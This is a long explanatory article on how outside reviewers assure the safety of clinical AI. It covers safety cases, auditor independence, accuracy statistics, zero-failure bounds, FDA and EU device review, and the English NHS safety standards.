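# External assurance of clinical AI: how outside reviewers judge safety and what evidence they expect

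## What it means to assure a clinical AI system from outside

External assurance is a judgement, by someone independent of both a system's developer and its deployer, that evidence supports a stated claim about the system's safety. The developer is the company that makes the system, and the deployer is the hospital, clinic or service that uses it on patients. Clinical AI systems range from software that warns of sepsis on hospital wards to chatbots that give health advice and programs that renew prescriptions. Since 2021, regulators, accrediting bodies, state officials, prosecutors and academic researchers have all reviewed clinical AI from outside, with different legal powers and very unequal access to the data.

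A hospital whose emergency department sees 60,000 patients a year might buy an AI triage tool that uses a nurse's notes and a patient's vital signs to flag people who should see a doctor at once. The department tries the tool on 300 patients and records no failures. The developer's brochure gives a high accuracy figure, the senior nurses like the tool, and the managers believe it is safe. They may well be right, but an outside reviewer needs evidence she can check. She can check whether a document states the tool's intended use, which covers what it is for, which patients it is for, and who should use it. She can also check which version ran during the trial, who picked the 300 patients, what counted as a failure, and whether anyone looked for failures afterwards. She needs the hospital's permission to check most of this and the developer's permission to check the rest.

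### Claim, argument and evidence

Safety engineers have a standard way of laying out such reasoning. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) define a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of some object, evidence as an artefact that establishes trustworthy facts, and an argument as the rule that connects them. For the hospital, the claim might be that the tool does not send urgently ill adults to the waiting room. The evidence is a spreadsheet of 300 records. The argument is everything that must be true for the spreadsheet to support the claim: the 300 patients resemble next winter's patients, the staff would have noticed a failure, and the software has not changed since. People easily leave the argument unwritten, but in this example it contains all the weaknesses, since nobody disputes the spreadsheet. A safety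 case is a document that sets out the claim, evidence and argument in full. The English health service requires one, together with a hazard log, which is a running record of the ways a system could harm a patient.

The assumption that the software stays unchanged is less reliable for AI than for most equipment. Lee and colleagues point out that many applications run on a model maintained by another company, which may update it without notice. If that happened a month after the trial, the 300 records would be evidence about software the hospital no longer runs.

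The managers' confidence adds nothing to the spreadsheet, because an outsider would see the same confidence whether or not the tool was safe. A team that runs many tests remembers the good results, and if it keeps the raw data to itself, nobody else can rerun the analysis and find the bad ones. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes two further problems. Commercial deadlines put pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of a review or sign off early, and close-knit teams slide into groupthink, in which people keep doubts to themselves and explain warnings away. The paper is about developers of the most capable general-purpose models, but the same problems apply to hospital software. The nurses, however, have seen things about the tool that no visiting reviewer will learn in a week, so the reviewer has reason to interview them.

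### Assurance and its neighbours

People in the field use "assurance" and "audit" inconsistently, so a report's label doesn't reliably show what the reviewer examined. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, borrow their distinction from business accounting, where an auditor checks a company's statements and records, and an assurance engagement also covers the processes that produced the records. In their usage, an audit examines what an AI system does, mostly after launch, and looks for failures to comply with a norm or rule. Assurance also examines how people built the system, covers the period from the first idea to daily use, and aims at improvement. Brundage and colleagues use "audit" more broadly, to include a company's governance, interviews with its staff and, at the deeper levels, years of monitoring, which is most of what Kim and colleagues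 call assurance.

An assurer who helps a developer repair a system and then grades it is partly grading her own advice. This is a drawback of the constructive approach that Kim and colleagues want. Brundage and colleagues ask for a strict boundary between assurance work and consulting, which seems safer when strangers have to rely on the verdict.

Certification and accreditation have firmer definitions. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, defines certification as written assurance from an independent body that a product, service or system meets specific requirements. A certificate covers only those requirements, so a hospital could hold a genuine one for its record-keeping that has no bearing on triage. ISO defines accreditation as formal recognition that a certification body itself works to international standards. (American hospitals use "accreditation" to mean an outside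 body's approval of the hospital.) ISO writes standards but does not certify anyone. Regulatory authorisation, unlike all of these, has legal force. A public authority permits a company to sell or use a product for a stated purpose, and where the law requires that permission, a certificate cannot replace it.

### A procedure for third-party assurance

Kim and colleagues also built a working procedure. The assurer first finds a named person for each of six roles: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end users, and members of affected communities. She interviews them about the stages of the system's life, from the decision that AI is worth using to monitoring in service, using a matrix of responsibilities to decide which stages to focus on with each person. She also collects data, code, models and documents. Then she grades the process and the outcome separately for each aspect of each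 stage, as "lagging", "basic", "intermediate" or "industry-leading".

The reviewer's report ends with one of four overall grades. Three are for systems the reviewer could examine: the system falls short of baseline expectations, meets the baseline without evidence of best practice, or meets best practice. The fourth is "inadequate access to perform the evaluation". This may be the most useful idea in the scheme for clinical AI, because a reviewer who is denied access can report the refusal as a finding. Brundage and colleagues go further and want the auditor to draw an adverse inference when a company withholds access without adequate justification, which is an established practice in financial auditing.

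There is still little evidence that the procedure works, as its designers acknowledge. They tried it on a tool that tagged business documents in a large private firm and on a system for allocating housing assistance in a public agency, with four interviews at the firm and seven at the agency. The interviews did reveal faults. An employee of the firm said the team had built "something that no one was asking for", and by then the firm had abandoned the tool. But the researchers did not collect the data, performance results or documentation of either system, so the trials tested the interviews but largely not the grading of outcomes, which in a clinical tool would include what happens to patients. One of the six outside experts they consulted could not imagine any organisation the expert knew submitting to third-party assurance, because internal teams know the business and the system better.

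### Product, organisation and setting

A reviewer also has to decide what she is reviewing. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for this kind of work, allows the object of an assessment to be almost anything to which requirements apply, including a product, a process, a claim, a person or an organisation. In clinical AI, she usually chooses between the product, the organisation, and the product in one setting.

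A product review examines the software as the developer ships it. The strongest test is external validation, which runs the model on patients and at sites that played no part in building it. An organisational review checks whether someone at the hospital is answerable for the tool, whether staff record incidents, and whether anyone has the authority to switch the software off. A review of the setting is narrower than either, covering one version of the tool in one department, with that department's patients, computers and night shift. The matching test is local validation, on the deployer's own patients and workflow.

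A good result for one object does not carry over to another. An accurate tool does little good in a department where the nurses have stopped looking at its flags, and a well-run hospital can buy a bad tool. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for judging the whole from only a part, such as one component tested in isolation. The managers of the imagined hospital make this error when they treat the brochure's accuracy figure, which the developer measured on other hospitals' patients, as a fact about their own department.

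### Degrees of independence

Kim and colleagues use "third party" to mean people outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Taken literally, that might include an employee of the same company who works on another team. Brundage and colleagues do not accept a company's internal audit department as independent. In practice, independence is a matter of degree and depends largely on who pays the reviewer, who chooses the test data and who may publish the result.

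The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from industrial pollution. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe a two-year field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. These auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true emissions were typically higher. The trial covered 473 plants, according to 3ie, an organisation that supports impact evaluations. For 233 of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had independent agencies re-check a random selection of reports. In the second year they added a bonus for accuracy. The auditors' reports became more truthful. Because the researchers changed several things together, comparing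 these plants with the rest cannot show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the auditors and how much from the threat of a re-check.

A fee that does not depend on the verdict helps keep an auditor independent, but Brundage and colleagues note that the auditor may still expect future work or continued access to depend on a favorable verdict. Other professions treat a client who supplies more than 10 or 15% of a firm's annual fees as a threat to the firm's independence. That limit is hard to stay under in a field with few buyers.

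Control of the test data can matter as much as money. A developer who picks the test patients can choose easy ones without falsifying any records. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to set their own measures and pass marks. They also want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on the test material, since a model that has been trained on the test questions will do better on them than on new ones. How thoroughly a reviewer can check the company's account depends on time and access. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. The lightest is a review of a few weeks to a few months, in which auditors largely accept the company's statements and cannot detect differences between its documents and its practice. At the next level, auditors spend months and rerun a sample of the company's own tests, which can expose cherry-picked results. Brundage and colleagues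 expect auditors to catch most deliberate concealment only above that level. They loosely estimate that the lightest level would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and the next $1 million or more. Those estimates are for the largest AI companies. A hospital's reviewer would work on a different scale but face the same trade-off between cost and depth.

Publication is the easiest of these controls to overlook. Brundage and colleagues report that outside assessments of AI mostly run under confidential contracts, that developers can substantially influence their timing, scope and publication, and that sometimes nobody discloses who the assessor was. If developers can veto publication, the public may see only the favourable reviews, even if every review is accurate. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), recommends that evaluators disclose as much as they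 can by default. The need to protect patient records and trade secrets limits what they can disclose. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a redacted summary and giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, a regulator.

### Four measures of accuracy

Suppose an independent reviewer does get her data. She runs the triage tool on 1,000 patients, and doctors later determine that 100 of them needed urgent care.

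| | Needed urgent care | Did not need it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool raised a flag | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Tool raised no flag | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of urgent patients the tool flags (80 out of 100, or 80%). Specificity is the share of non-urgent patients it doesn't flag (810 out of 900, or 90%). Positive predictive value is the share of flags that are correct (80 out of 170, or 47%). A nurse deciding whether to stop other work and answer a flag most needs to know the positive predictive value. Sensitivity takes into account the 20 urgent patients the tool missed, who are still in the waiting room.

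Positive predictive value falls when the condition is rarer, even if the software stays the same. Suppose only 10 of another 1,000 patients need urgent care. At the same sensitivity and specificity, the tool flags 8 of those 10 and 99 of the other 990. Only 8 of the 107 flags are right, or 7.5%, so staff must answer more than 13 flags for each urgent patient they find. A developer who tests the tool on a ward full of very sick people will therefore measure a higher positive predictive value than a hospital that uses it on everyone who walks in. *The First Positive* works through an extreme case, a disease that affects one person in 250,000 and a test that never misses it. If the test never gives a false alarm, its positive predictive value is 100%. With one false alarm in every 13,000 healthy people, the value drops to 4.9%.

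The fourth measure, area under the curve, applies to tools that produce a score. Somebody has to choose the threshold score at which the tool raises a flag, and a lower threshold catches more urgent patients but produces more false alarms. Plotting sensitivity against the false-alarm rate (one minus specificity) for every possible threshold gives a curve. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen urgent patient scores higher than a randomly chosen non-urgent one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect ranking. The measure is useful for comparing models because it needs no threshold and does not depend on how common the condition is. For the same reasons, a hospital cannot use it alone to work out how many patients the tool will miss or how many false alarms staff will face. It could be identical in the two groups above, even though their positive predictive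 values are 47% and 7.5%.

### When nothing has gone wrong

The hospital's own evidence was of another kind: 300 patients and no recorded failure. Let *p* be the true chance that the tool fails on any one patient. The chance that it gets through one patient without failing is 1 − *p*, and through *n* independent patients (1 − *p*)^*n*. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a clean record becomes. The reviewer looks for the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

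(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This is the upper limit, at 95% confidence, on the failure rate when no failures have been observed, and statisticians call it the rule of three.

Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, presented the rule to surgeons, crediting a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley, and recommended it for more than 30 cases. Even at 20 cases, it gives 15%, close to the exact answer of 14%. Eypasch applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb because of a torn blood vessel. The highest true risk compatible with these records ranged from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100, depending on the series.

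For the imagined hospital, the limit is 3/300, or 1%. In a department with 60,000 patients a year, the trial therefore cannot rule out 600 failures annually. To lower the limit to one in 1,000, the hospital would need about 3,000 cases without a failure. The same arithmetic applies to chatbot tests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a test with no harmful answers to 520 prompts cannot rule out a rate of 0.57%, and that the largest test suite it reviewed, with 2,100 prompts, cannot bring the limit below 0.14%. The reviewer must also count only the cases in which the failure could occur. If the failure is sending an urgent patient to the waiting room, only urgent patients count. If 30 of the 300 are urgent, *n* is 30 and the limit is 10%.

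In *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, Quigley, Revie and Dawson object that the rule of three gives only a worst case, when decision makers also want a best guess. They propose 2/(5*n*) for the best guess. In one of their examples, a hospital changes its sepsis care and then sees no avoidable deaths in 50 patients, where the national rate is 1 in 100. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 6%, while their formula gives 0.8%, which suggests an improvement. But a hospital that had changed nothing and still had a 1% risk would see no avoidable deaths in 50 patients about 60% of the time. The best guess is useful for planning, but a reviewer deciding whether evidence supports a safety claim needs the upper limit.

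The limit holds only if the cases are independent and representative, which reviewers cannot confirm from the spreadsheet. If the software misreads every temperature from a particular thermometer, its failures will cluster, and 300 patients from a month when nobody used that thermometer provide much less evidence than 300 independent trials would. The cases are unrepresentative if, for example, the trial covers only adults seen on weekdays but the results are applied to children seen at three in the morning.

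The hardest assumption to meet is that somebody would have noticed a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who pool medical studies, advises them to check, for any report of "zero events", how thoroughly the investigators looked, in how many patients and for how long. A tool with the 80% sensitivity in the table would be expected to miss about six of the hospital's 30 urgent patients. If the log shows no misses, the nurses may have caught all six, or nobody may have connected a patient's collapse two hours later with the queue she had been put in.

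Hospitals do overlook harm on that scale. *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, a report by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), checked whether hospitals' own systems had recorded harms that an earlier review had found among patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people. The systems had missed 49% of the 266 events, according to Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025). In many cases staff had not regarded the event as harm, or said that recording it was not standard practice. These were harms of every kind, and nobody knows the corresponding figure for AI triage. But if staff notice only half of a tool's failures, the chance of a clean record rises to (1 − *p*/2)^*n* and the upper limit doubles to 6/*n*. A clean record for the hospital's 300 patients would then be consistent with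 up to 1,200 failures a year.

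## The file a device regulator reads before a product is sold

The hospital in the first section's example could not check much of what it needed to know about its triage tool without the developer's permission. A regulator can require that information before allowing a sale. In the United States, a company usually has to send a file to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a medical device that contains AI, and the agency's staff decide whether the product may go on the market.

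Some clinical software may reach patients without FDA review because it does not legally count as a device. *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), a briefing from the Congressional Research Service, lists the software that Congress has excluded from the definition. The exclusions cover programs for hospital administration, healthy living and record-keeping. They also cover some programs that advise clinicians, if they meet conditions such as letting the clinician independently review the basis for the advice. Developers can find it hard to tell whether their product is a device.

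The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025) is the fullest public account of what device reviewers want. The agency based it on its experience reviewing AI devices. The guidance is not binding, and a company may satisfy the law in another way. It was still a draft in October 2026. The FDA had put the final version on its second-tier list for fiscal 2026 (*CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*), then made it a top priority for fiscal 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

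### What the product is and how it could cause harm

The file begins with a description of the device. The FDA asks the company to state that the product uses AI, what its inputs and outputs are, who will use it and with what training, and how much it automates compared with current care. The rest of the evidence has to match this description. The reviewer also needs to know which settings a customer can change. If a hospital can move the threshold at which the triage tool raises a flag, the tool's sensitivity depends on the threshold the hospital chooses. The agency therefore asks who may change a setting, and whether the change applies to one patient, one site or a whole hospital network.

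The file also covers the user interface and the labelling. The company can show the screens in drawings or a recorded video. Labelling includes the manual and any other written material that accompanies the product. It should give the source and size of the training and test data, the performance figures with their confidence intervals, and the known limitations. The reviewer can use this material to judge whether a nurse would have the right information when she needed it. Some of the details are as basic as what a data field means. The FDA notes that a hospital and a manufacturer may both have a field called "sex", but one uses it for sex at birth and the other for what the patient reports. A model that receives the wrong one may still produce an answer with high confidence.

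The risk management file serves much the same purpose as a hazard log. The company identifies what could go wrong, both in normal use and when something fails, estimates each risk, and explains how it has reduced the unacceptable ones. The reviewer can then check whether the company has missed a hazard or relied on a weak control. For AI, the FDA pays particular attention to the risk that people will misunderstand information or never receive it. If a nurse takes the absence of a flag to mean that a patient can safely wait, the patient may come to harm even though the software worked as designed.

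Companies often control that kind of risk with a warning on the screen or a line in the manual. To check whether the warning works, usability testers have the intended users try the device and look for mistakes and misreadings. The agency has a more formal procedure, called human factors validation, for cases where a mistake could cause serious harm, and it suggests similar tests for lesser risks.

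### What the model learned from

The longest list of requests concerns data, because the FDA regards the model as part of the device's "mechanism of action", much as a chemical is in a drug. The reviewer wants to know whether the model learned to recognise the disease or something that merely accompanied it in the training data. One of the agency's examples is a set of skin photographs in which the melanomas have a ruler beside them. If a ruler appeared in 90% of the melanoma pictures and 10% of the pictures of harmless moles, a program that detected only rulers would have 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, but it would find no melanomas in a clinic where nobody uses rulers.

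Testing on more photographs from the same source would not expose this fault, because those photographs would contain the same rulers. For this reason the FDA says that test data should generally come from different sites than the training data, and that the company should keep the test data away from the people building the model. It suggests at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. It also asks how the company established the right answer for each test case, because a test can't show that a model is more accurate than the answers used to grade it. If doctors decided, the reviewer needs to know how many there were, what they could see, and how often they disagreed.

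According to the trade publication MedTech Dive, the agency's device chief, Michelle Tarver, told a conference that developers are required to train all AI algorithms on data that reflect the intended population, and should validate them in that population too. The draft only recommends this, though a company that ignored the recommendation would have to persuade the reviewer some other way.

The account of model development covers the model's architecture, how the company trained it, how it chose any threshold, and whether it started from a model already trained on other data. The FDA wants enough detail for a competent practitioner to build an equivalent model. The detail helps the reviewer find likely weaknesses and decide which tests to require. It also reveals any dependence on another company's model, which the hospital in the example might never have learned about.

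### How well it works, and for whom

For validation, the company submits a study protocol, with success criteria fixed in advance, and the results. The reviewer checks that nobody adjusted the model after seeing the test data, and that the company tested the same version it plans to sell. If the versions differ, the FDA asks the company to assess how the difference could affect safety.

The file should also break down the results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, type of disease, site and equipment, because a good average can hide a bad result in one group. In the first section's table, the triage tool flagged 80 of 100 urgent patients. Suppose 80 of the 100 were under 75 and the tool flagged 68 of them, a sensitivity of 85%. It then flagged only 12 of the 20 who were 75 or older, or 60%, which would matter to a hospital with many older patients.

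Twenty patients are too few to show whether the tool works worse for older patients. The 95% confidence interval for 12 out of 20 runs from about 36% to 81%, so the tool might be nearly as good for older patients as for younger ones, or much worse. The FDA asks for subgroup studies large enough to give a statistically firm answer only when the company makes a specific claim about that group. Otherwise it asks for "reasonable numbers". As a result, a subgroup table in an FDA file can more easily suggest a problem than rule one out. The compromise is practical, though, because a study with firm answers for every combination of age, race and scanner would be enormous.

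The reviewer must also decide whether to judge the model alone or the clinicians using it. A standalone test compares the model's output with the right answer. In a reader study, clinicians interpret the same cases with and without the device, to measure whether it helps them interpret cases better. The FDA says that reader studies are typically the main evidence for products that help doctors interpret medical images. For the triage tool, a standalone test could show that the flags are accurate, but only a study with nurses could show that nurses act on the flags and don't neglect unflagged patients.

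### After the sale

An AI device can perform worse over time even if its software stays the same, for example because the patient population changes, a hospital buys a new scanner, or staff start entering data differently. A performance monitoring plan describes how the company will collect data once the device is in use, what changes it will look for, and how it will correct problems and inform users. The reviewer uses the plan to judge whether the company would notice a decline.

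The monitoring plan is potentially the most valuable part of the file, since no test before launch can cover what happens three years later. But most AI devices reach the market through a route called 510(k), and the FDA generally does not require a monitoring plan for them unless the rules for that type of device do. All manufacturers must still report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions, but these reports depend on somebody noticing the problem. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress has told the FDA to report on whether it needs new powers to oversee AI devices after deployment.

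The cybersecurity section covers deliberate interference. An attacker might slip false records into the training data, alter an input so that the model misclassifies it, or extract patients' details from the model. The FDA asks for at least two kinds of test, one in which testers feed the software malformed inputs and one in which they try to break in. The reviewer can tell from the results whether the company looked for weaknesses or only asserted that the product was secure. According to the Congressional Research Service, the law requires makers of many connected devices to submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after the sale.

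### Three routes to the market

How much of this evidence a company needs depends largely on its regulatory route. The FDA sorts devices into Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate) and Class III (high). A Class III device generally needs premarket approval (PMA), which requires clinical evidence that the device is safe and effective. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can use the De Novo route. The agency then creates a category for it and may attach special controls, which are requirements that later products of the same type must also meet.

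Most AI devices are in Class II and take the 510(k) route. The company has to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, called the predicate. The comparison covers intended use, technology and performance. By June 2026 the FDA had authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, most of them in radiology, cardiology and neurology, according to the Congressional Research Service.

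The FDA allows a company to use a conventional device as the predicate for an AI product if the two have the same intended use and the AI does not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. This is the main reason that most AI devices reach patients without a new clinical trial. Alexander Everhart, an expert on device regulation at Washington University in St. Louis, told Reuters that makers satisfy the rules by citing earlier devices that had no AI (*As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, 2026, carried by Tuoi Tre News). He doubts that the FDA's traditional approach can ensure that AI products are safe and effective.

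There is a reasonable case for the 510(k) route when a program measures the same thing on the same scans as an older program. The company can test it on thousands of stored scans with known diagnoses, while a trial with new patients would take years and might add little. The case is weaker when the AI changes what clinicians do, because stored scans contain no information about that. Clearance means the FDA has found that the new product compares acceptably with an old one, but it does not establish that patients do better when doctors use the product.

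Generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, fits this system poorly because its outputs are open-ended and few older devices resemble it. In June 2026 the Congressional Research Service found no sign that the FDA had authorised any generative AI device, although the FDA had given "breakthrough" status in March to a patient-facing application from RecovryAI. The FDA has said in a presentation that such products may need the De Novo route, with special controls that could include a monitoring plan. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper asking for views on how to assess and monitor them.

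### What an outsider can see

The file is confidential, but the FDA publishes a summary for most authorised devices. For an AI device, the FDA recommends that the summary describe how the product uses AI, the class of model, the size and source of the datasets, the demographic make-up of the patients, and how the company kept test data separate from training data. It also recommends covering statistical uncertainty and any plans for updates. The company leaves out trade secrets, confidential commercial information and anything that identifies patients.

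A doctor at the imagined hospital could read the triage tool's summary to see how the test patients compared with her own and whether they included children. If all the test sites were large teaching hospitals and hers was a small rural one, she would have a reason to run a local validation before trusting the figures. She could also check whether the salesman's claims matched the authorised use.

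But she could not recalculate the sensitivity, because she would not have the patient records. If the summary gave only an overall figure, she could not work out how the tool performed at each site. She would not have the risk management file either, so she couldn't tell whether the company had considered the hazard that worried her. Some companies on the 510(k) route don't publish a summary, and may instead file a statement promising to supply the safety and effectiveness information to anyone who asks in writing.

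The agency also suggests an optional model card, a short standard description of what a model is for, how the company tested it, and where it falls short. The card would make products easier to compare, and the FDA cites research showing that model cards can increase users' trust and understanding. More trust is an improvement only if the card is accurate, and readers have to rely on the company and the FDA reviewer to ensure that it is.

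### Permission to change the software

The FDA regulates devices on the assumption that they will stay much the same after authorisation, and significant changes normally require a new submission. This works better for an artificial hip than for a model that its maker wants to retrain every few months. In 2022 Congress therefore gave the agency power to authorise a predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer sets out future changes.

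The FDA first issued final guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI in December 2024 and replaced it in August 2025. Under the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2025), a plan has three parts: a description of the changes the manufacturer intends to make, the methods it will use to develop, test and introduce them, and an assessment of their impact. The guidance also explains which changes still need a new submission and includes a flowchart for deciding (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

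One of the agency's examples is software that monitors patients' vital signs in intensive care and sounds an alarm when they become unstable. According to StarFish Medical, a device design company, the plan in this example lets the manufacturer retrain the model on new data to reduce false alarms. If the retrained model's sensitivity stays within a margin fixed in advance, the manufacturer can release the model without asking the agency again.

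Suppose the authorised version catches 90% of unstable episodes and the plan permits a loss of two percentage points. The manufacturer then has to show that the new version catches at least 88%. If the new version scores 90% on 200 test episodes, the margin of error is about four points, so its true sensitivity could be 86% and the manufacturer cannot release it under the plan. If it scores 90% on 1,000 episodes, the margin of error is just under two points and it narrowly passes. A reviewer therefore needs to check the size of the test as well as the permitted loss.

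The plan would not cover a new function, such as having the monitor predict instability an hour ahead as well as detect it. According to StarFish Medical, a manufacturer is presumed to need a new submission for any change the plan doesn't describe, and also when it can't follow the agreed protocol.

Without these plans, manufacturers would have to make repeated submissions or leave their models unimproved. The plans also shift some of the checking to the manufacturer, since the FDA approves the method but does not authorise each new version before its release. A hospital that validated the old version on its own patients has to decide whether to repeat the work. It should at least learn of the change, because the manufacturer must update the labelling to tell users about the plan and any changes made under it.

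### A private reviewer in Europe

In the European Union, the reviewer is usually a private company. Under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, the manufacturer chooses and pays a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated to assess devices. The notified body audits the manufacturer's quality system and reviews its technical file, which contains much of the same information as an FDA submission. It also reviews the clinical evaluation, in which the manufacturer assembles and appraises the clinical evidence for the device. That evidence can come from a new trial, published studies, or data on an equivalent device. If the notified body is satisfied, it issues a certificate that lasts up to five years.

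Most makers of the lowest-risk devices can declare their own compliance. But the regulation puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in a higher class, so the triage tool would need review by a notified body. For devices in the middle classes, the notified body reviews the technical files for a representative sample of a manufacturer's products, so it may not read every file.

In the Gujarat pollution experiment, auditors reported falsely when the plants they inspected chose and paid them, which is a reason to worry about this arrangement. The European rules include some safeguards. A manufacturer cannot apply to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment and must disclose earlier refusals. National authorities supervise the notified bodies, which must also make unannounced visits to manufacturers. But the manufacturer still chooses its reviewer. American manufacturers also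 pay the FDA a fee, but they cannot choose a more lenient regulator instead.

The public also sees less in Europe, because the regulation requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and devices in the highest risk class, which excludes most diagnostic software.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds a second set of duties. It treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs a notified body's review. The manufacturer must then manage risks, control the quality of its training data, keep logs, and design the system so that people can oversee it. The system must also meet requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The notified body checks all this as part of the ordinary device review. Hospitals also have duties, including assigning competent people to oversee the system.

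As adopted, the Act applied these duties to medical devices from August 2, 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to August 2, 2028 at the latest. The following month it proposed revising device law so that the high-risk requirements would no longer apply directly to medical devices.

### Who reads the file

Even a thorough file needs reviewers who can find its weak points. Around 2022 the FDA began to hire more AI specialists, many of them for its Division of Imaging, Diagnostics and Software Reliability. Former staff told Reuters, in a report carried by Tuoi Tre News, that the specialists tried to "break" the models by testing them in various clinical situations. The specialists also explained the technology to senior regulators, some of whom, in one former employee's view, had no idea how it worked.

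The unit had about 40 people in early 2025, but about 15 then left or lost their jobs in the Trump administration's cost-cutting campaign. The Digital Health Center of Excellence, which wrote policy on AI devices, lost about a third of its roughly 30 staff. Two former employees said some reviewers' workloads had nearly doubled since. One former reviewer said that without enough resources, "things are more likely to be missed".

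Andrew Nixon, a spokesman for the health department, replied that the FDA applies the same rigorous standards to AI devices as to any other product, that patient safety is its highest priority, and that it is still recruiting experts in digital health and AI. Both accounts can be true, because an agency can keep its standards while each reviewer has less time to apply them. The staffing figures come from insiders who spoke to Reuters, and no one has published a measure of how many faults reviewers catch, so outsiders can't tell whether they now catch fewer.

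### Does the file predict safety?

If premarket evidence works as intended, devices with better evidence should have fewer problems later. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Fraser and Caiani, 2026) tested this by measuring the time from authorisation to recall for 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by the end of August 2024. A recall removes or corrects a product, and for software it may only be an update. Companies had recalled 43 of the devices (4.8%), after a median of 458 days.

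Ren and colleagues compared devices whose clinical studies had been published with devices for which information about clinical studies was missing. The second group had a hazard ratio of 1.39, meaning that at any given time its devices were 39% more likely to be recalled. But the 95% credible interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52. Given the data and the model's assumptions, the true ratio probably lies in that range, which includes 1 (no difference) and values below 1 (fewer recalls among devices with missing information). Ren and colleagues conclude that missing information was associated with a higher chance of recall. Their estimate is above 1, but the data are also compatible with no effect.

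A clearer answer was unlikely with so few recalls. If 43 recalls divide about evenly between two groups, the standard error of the logarithm of the hazard ratio is roughly √(1/21 + 1/22), or 0.3. In a conventional analysis, the estimated ratio would then have to be at least about 1.8 for the 95% interval to exclude 1. Ren and colleagues also used a statistical method that pulls weak effects towards 1, which reduces false positives but makes a modest real effect harder to detect.

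Some associations with recall were stronger. Devices flagged by a tool that gathers safety reports after sale had a hazard ratio of 4.28 (interval 1.01 to 13.10). Devices with reports of incorrect use had a ratio of 3.33, although the interval (0.97 to 10.71) just includes 1. A link between reported problems and recalls is unsurprising, since a company may recall a device because of those problems. But the result for incorrect use also suggests that the parts of the file about users and usability deserve as much of a reviewer's time as the accuracy figures.

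A research letter in *JAMA Health Forum* in August 2025, by a team from Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale, counted recalls differently. According to Tuoi Tre News, the team linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls, about three each, and found that 43% of the recalls came less than a year after authorisation, about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules. Early recalls suggest that the faults were already there when the FDA authorised the devices, and that a better test might have found them. Companies may also watch new AI products more closely, or software faults may come to light sooner than worn-out parts do.

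Both teams worked without the confidential files. A device with no published study may have had a good one that its maker kept private, so the comparison by Ren and colleagues reflects the public record more than what the FDA reviewer read. Every device in both studies had also passed the review. To measure how much protection the review gives, researchers would need to know what would have happened if the products that the FDA turned away or companies withdrew had been sold, and those products have no recall records.

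## The clinical safety case in the English health service

The National Health Service (NHS) in England has two safety standards for health IT. DCB0129 requires the manufacturer to write a safety case, and DCB0160 requires the organisation that deploys the system to write another. The manufacturer must share its safety case report with the deployer, as Shahidipour (2026) explains in *DCB Standards vs ISO 14971*. An English hospital can therefore often see a close equivalent of the manufacturer's risk management file, which an American hospital buying an AI device normally cannot see.

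The NHS introduced the standards in 2009, and the current versions date from 2018, according to the *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* by NHS England, the body that leads the service. The standards cover health IT, including AI products, whether or not the law counts it as a medical device. NHS England acknowledges in the review that they do not adequately address AI.

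Shahidipour, a regulatory specialist at NHS England, lists two exceptions: software built into a physical device, such as an insulin pump, and standalone medical software that is not part of a health IT system. He also compares the standards with ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. ISO 14971 covers risks to users as well as patients, but it lets manufacturers keep the risk management file private and disclose only the risks that remain after controls are applied. A manufacturer that has followed ISO 14971 must still comply with DCB0129 where DCB0129 applies.

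### From plan to signature

An organisation follows much the same steps under both standards. It first writes a clinical risk management plan, which states what the system is for, who will do the safety work, how they will score risks and how much risk the organisation will accept. Setting the acceptable risk before testing matters because a team that sets it after seeing the results can always choose a level that the system meets.

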